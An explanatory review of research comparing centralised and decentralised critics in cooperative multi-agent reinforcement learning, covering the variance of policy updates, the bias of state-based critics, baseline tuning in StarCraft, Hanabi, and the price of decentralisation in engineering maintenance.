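A centralised critic is not generally better than independent learning. Once centralised and independent critics have learned accurate values, both update each actor in the same direction on average, but the centralised critic's updates are usually noisier. A centralised critic can still do better while the critics are learning, mainly when individual agents can't observe something that affects the return. The two often perform equally well in benchmarks, and some of the largest gaps in either direction come from poorly tuned baselines.

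### The same direction, with more noise

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compares critics that receive one agent's history and action with critics that receive every agent's histories and actions. In both cases, each actor acts on its own.

One of their examples is a game about breakfast. Agent 1 chooses cereal or pickles, and agent 2 chooses milk or vodka. The team earns 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each agent picks either option with probability 1/2. A centralised critic values cereal at 3 when agent 2 chose milk and at 0 when it chose vodka. Agent 1's own critic doesn't take agent 2's choice as input, so it learns the averages, 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. Agent 1's update is the critic's value times +2 for cereal or −2 for pickles, and a positive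 update makes cereal more likely.

| Joint action | Update with a centralised critic | Update with agent 1's own critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal, milk | +6 | +3 |
| Cereal, vodka | 0 | +3 |
| Pickles, milk | 0 | −1 |
| Pickles, vodka | −2 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 2 |

The general proof works the same way. A fully trained decentralised critic has already averaged out the teammates' choices, as in Kuba and colleagues' comparison of joint and own-action critics. In this game, COMA's baseline lowers the centralised critic's standard deviation from 3 to 2, but if agent 1's own critic also subtracts its average value, its updates have no noise.

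Teammates' observations, like their actions, add noise to an actor's updates when the critic conditions on them. Suppose an agent earns r if its action matches a random yes-or-no signal that only its teammate sees, and −r if it doesn't. A critic that sees only the agent's own observations correctly values both actions at 0. A centralised critic also sees the signal, so it values the matching action at r and the other at −r, but the actor can't use this difference because it never sees the signal.

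Both results assume that the critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, that agents remember a fixed number of past steps, and that all the actors have the same form. Neither argument requires a shared reward, so both also apply to a firm whose critic predicts only its own profit.

Lyu and colleagues also challenge the common claim that a centralised critic makes agents more cooperative. The Climb Game poses the same problem as the game on which VDN and QMIX failed. Two agents earn 11 if both choose the first of three actions, but with a random partner that action averages −6.3, while the third averages 3.7. A centralised critic quickly learns that the best joint action is worth 11. But the actor still learns to avoid the first action, because it receives −30 or 0 whenever its partner chooses a different one. Over 50 runs, teams with either a centralised or an independent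 critic settled on the third action and a reward of 5, while a single controller for both agents learned to earn 11.

### When the critics are still learning

In practice, critics never finish learning because the policies keep changing. As in Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent's own critic has to relearn its values whenever another agent changes its policy, even though the immediate reward of each joint action stays the same. The choice is therefore between a decentralised critic that lags behind these changes and a centralised critic that passes more noise to the actor. In the electricity-market test, where independent critics learned from old experience, the lag was the larger problem.

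Lyu and colleagues tested basic actor-critic methods with 20 runs per setting. Centralised and decentralised critics performed similarly in most tasks, including predator-prey and StarCraft. In three navigation tasks, decentralised critics reached good solutions more reliably. They also did better in Dec-Tiger, a game with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening gives a reward of −2 and the right answer 85% of the time. The team gets 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Teams with a centralised critic learned to open an agreed door without listening, which avoids the −100 but gives an average reward of −15.

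In another task, agents had to catch a moving target together on a grid. As the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, teams with a centralised critic fell further behind. Lyu and colleagues attribute this entirely to noise from the larger number of possible observations, although a larger grid is also harder to explore.

### Critics that receive only the state

Amato points out that in Dec-Tiger, a critic that receives only the true state gives no credit for listening. In *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) calculate how large this bias can be even if the critic's values are exact. In their example, the agents listen twice and then open the more promising door.

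Suppose both agents hear the tiger on the right in the first round. The tiger is there with 97% probability, and a critic that receives their histories gives listening again a value of 13.9. A critic that receives only the state gives the same action a value of −16.2 whichever door the tiger is behind, so averaging over the tiger's possible positions still gives −16.2. The state critic's value is lower because it averages over everything the agents might have heard, including the 25.5% of cases in which they hear the tiger on opposite sides and may open different doors.

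Even when a state critic is unbiased, its policy updates are at least as noisy as those from a history critic. For example, a barista who doesn't know whether a customer wants coffee or tea earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, a critic that receives the barista's history values serving tea at 0. A critic that receives the state, which includes the customer's preference, values it at 1 or −1, so the updates vary from customer to customer.

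The bias of a state-based critic rarely shows up in popular benchmarks. It disappears if agents respond only to their latest observation and the state fully determines that observation, as in the original MADDPG experiments. StarCraft comes close to this case because units that an agent can't see are usually too far away to affect its decision. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics, the state critic did best in most StarCraft battles, perhaps because the state is a short, clean summary and a long history contains outdated information. A critic that received both the state and the histories did best in Dec-Tiger and two grid-world tasks, where agents had to gather information or keep track of a teammate.

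The form of the critic's input also matters. Yu and colleagues found that giving MAPPO's critic a list of all the agents' observations worked badly in StarCraft battles with many units, because the list was so long. The simulator's state summary worked better but fell short in the harder battles, probably because it leaves out details such as which actions an agent can currently take.

### StarCraft and the tuning of baselines

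*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether hard cooperative tasks require a joint value function, as many researchers then assumed. It used independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations, but all the agents learn from the team reward. IPPO beat QMIX in three difficult battles. Its win rates were also much higher than those another group had reported for MAPPO.

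A year later, Yu and colleagues tuned all three methods with searches of similar size. The table gives median win rates in percent for the three battles.

| Battle | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |

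MAPPO went from 0% to 100% in one battle without any change to the basic idea, so the 2020 gap was weak evidence about centralised critics. The settings that mattered look minor, such as whether PPO learns from each batch of experience all at once or in several pieces. Learning from the whole batch was best in 22 of 23 battles, and splitting it into four pieces made MAPPO fail in every battle Yu and colleagues selected for that comparison.

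PPO may also reduce the need for a centralised critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed PPO's limit on how far one update can change a policy, and IPPO then did poorly in all six battles they tried. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore its performance. They think the limit keeps each agent's policy from changing abruptly, which makes the environment steadier for its teammates. If so, the limit partly solves a problem that researchers had used the centralised critic to address.

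*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* made a broader comparison of independent learning, centralised policy-gradient methods and value factorisation. According to Yu and colleagues, PPO-based methods often did well in that comparison, while COMA, which has a centralised critic, performed clearly worse than QMIX and MADDPG.

### A 26-point gap on one task

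*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) reports a dramatic recent result in favour of centralised training. Reward shaping means adding a bonus to the reward to guide learning. Akella gave each agent a small network that learned a bonus from that agent's observations, and compared this method with MAPPO and IPPO, which used a fixed bonus for approaching and covering landmarks. The task was Simple Spread, the cooperative navigation task, with three agents and three landmarks. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds.

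| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO, fixed bonus | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent learning, learned bonus | −24.20 | 0.89 |

The learned bonus did no better than the fixed one, which is a useful negative result for that design. Akella also concludes that independent learning has a fundamental limit on this task, but this is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results on the same task, where IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally over ten runs.

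Several details suggest that the gap comes from the setup. MAPPO used a higher learning rate than the other two methods and made four passes over each batch instead of three. Yu and colleagues found that rescaling the critic's targets was essential on this task, but Akella's list of settings doesn't include this step. MAPPO's returns at the start of training ranged from about −20 to +19 across seeds, a spread wider than the gap.

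The scores are also hard to interpret. The task's own reward only subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can't be above zero, and MAPPO's positive score must come from the bonuses. Yet MAPPO covered less than a third as many landmarks as IPPO, which Akella attributes to clever positioning that keeps the total distance low. The reported effect size is 2.84, but the printed means and standard deviations imply about 42.

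### What the agents can't observe, and how many there are

*SMACv2* (2022) shows that a policy whose only input is the current time step can win a substantial share of games in many of the original StarCraft battles. This also made StarCraft a poor place to compare critics, since a test that agents can do well on without observing anything is unlikely to show which critic makes better use of observations. The new version generates its battles at random, so agents have to react to what they see, and it adds a variant that hides more from them.

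Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, is a better test. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards during training, and IPPO's did not. Yu and colleagues report these average scores, out of a maximum of 25:

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

The centralised critic's advantage grew with every added player. In StarCraft too, the only large difference came in the battle with the biggest team, 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 94% and IPPO 70%. In the other 22 battles, MAPPO's better version was within 4 percentage points of IPPO. The targets of decentralised critics become less stable as teams grow, and in these tests that seems to have mattered more than the noise from a centralised critic, which can also grow with the number of agents.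 Because of that noise, Lyu and colleagues had expected decentralised critics to do better in larger teams.

In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) directly varied how much information was hidden from the agents. In their battle simulator, each unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it, and designers can place enemies out of sight. They measured each critic's error by comparing its estimates with returns from many simulated games. The centralised critic was much more accurate in two scenarios where enemies start hidden, but had little or no advantage where the agents' own observations were enough. IPPO won more often than MAPPO in three of the eight scenarios, two of which were designed so that local observations would be enough.

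Teams with more accurate critics tended to earn higher returns, with a correlation of −0.82 between critic error and return. This doesn't prove that the better critics caused the better play, because a strong team's outcomes may be easier to predict. When Lee and colleagues matched trained teams against one another, MAPPO had the best average record.

Results from one kind of cooperative task may not carry over to others. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods with top results in StarCraft and simulated football can do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks, including some where agents observe images.

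### When the agents' choices depend on each other

Benchmarks usually compare learning methods with one another, so they don't show how far the methods are from the best possible result. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used systems small enough that they could compute a nearly optimal central plan. Four components, such as parts of an electricity grid, wear out over time. Each component has its own agent, which can repair it, inspect it or do nothing. The agents share the total cost, which includes a large penalty when the whole system is likely to fail.

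The researchers varied how many components the system needs in order to work. If it needs all four, each agent should simply keep its own component in good condition. If it needs only one, the agents should maintain a few cheap components and let the others fail, so each agent's best choice depends on what the others are doing. They define the price of decentralisation as

(cost with separate agents − cost of the best central plan) / cost of the best central plan.

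This price averaged 0.3% when the system needed all four components and 10.3% when it needed only one, across seven methods that choose each agent's action separately. The next table gives the price in percent for two pairs of methods that differ mainly in their critics, calculated from each method's best of ten runs.

| Components needed | Actor-critic, centralised | Actor-critic, independent | MAPPO | IPPO |
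|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

The centralised critic helped most in the hardest case, and much less with PPO than with the simpler actor-critic method. When two components were needed, IPPO beat MAPPO. The table reports best runs, so it doesn't show how reliable each method is. IPPO's results varied less than MAPPO's when one component was enough. The PPO methods trained for 20 million steps and the simpler ones for 2.5 million, so only comparisons within each pair are fair.

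Value factorisation was particularly weak in systems with spare components. Suppose two components have failed, each repair costs 10, and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs only one working component, the team pays 10 when one agent repairs and 20 when both do. But if an agent's partner repairs half the time, repairing costs the team 15 on average and waiting costs 55, so VDN learns to repair both. If the system needs both components, repairing both is correct. In the four-component experiments, QMIX was practically optimal when all four had to work and lost 12.5% when one was enough.

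The actor-critic agents could coordinate to some extent without communicating. In the best run with a centralised critic on the system that needed only one working component, two agents each repaired their component every five steps, with their repairs offset by three steps, and the other two let theirs fail. Even the worst method in the table cost much less than a well-tuned maintenance rule, whose cost was 39% above the optimum in that system.

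Giving the actors more information during execution did not close the rest of the gap. One method let every actor see the condition of all four components but still chose each action separately. Its gap to the optimum was 6.8%, slightly worse than that of the best method with local actors. Two methods that chose all four actions jointly came within about 1% of the optimum.
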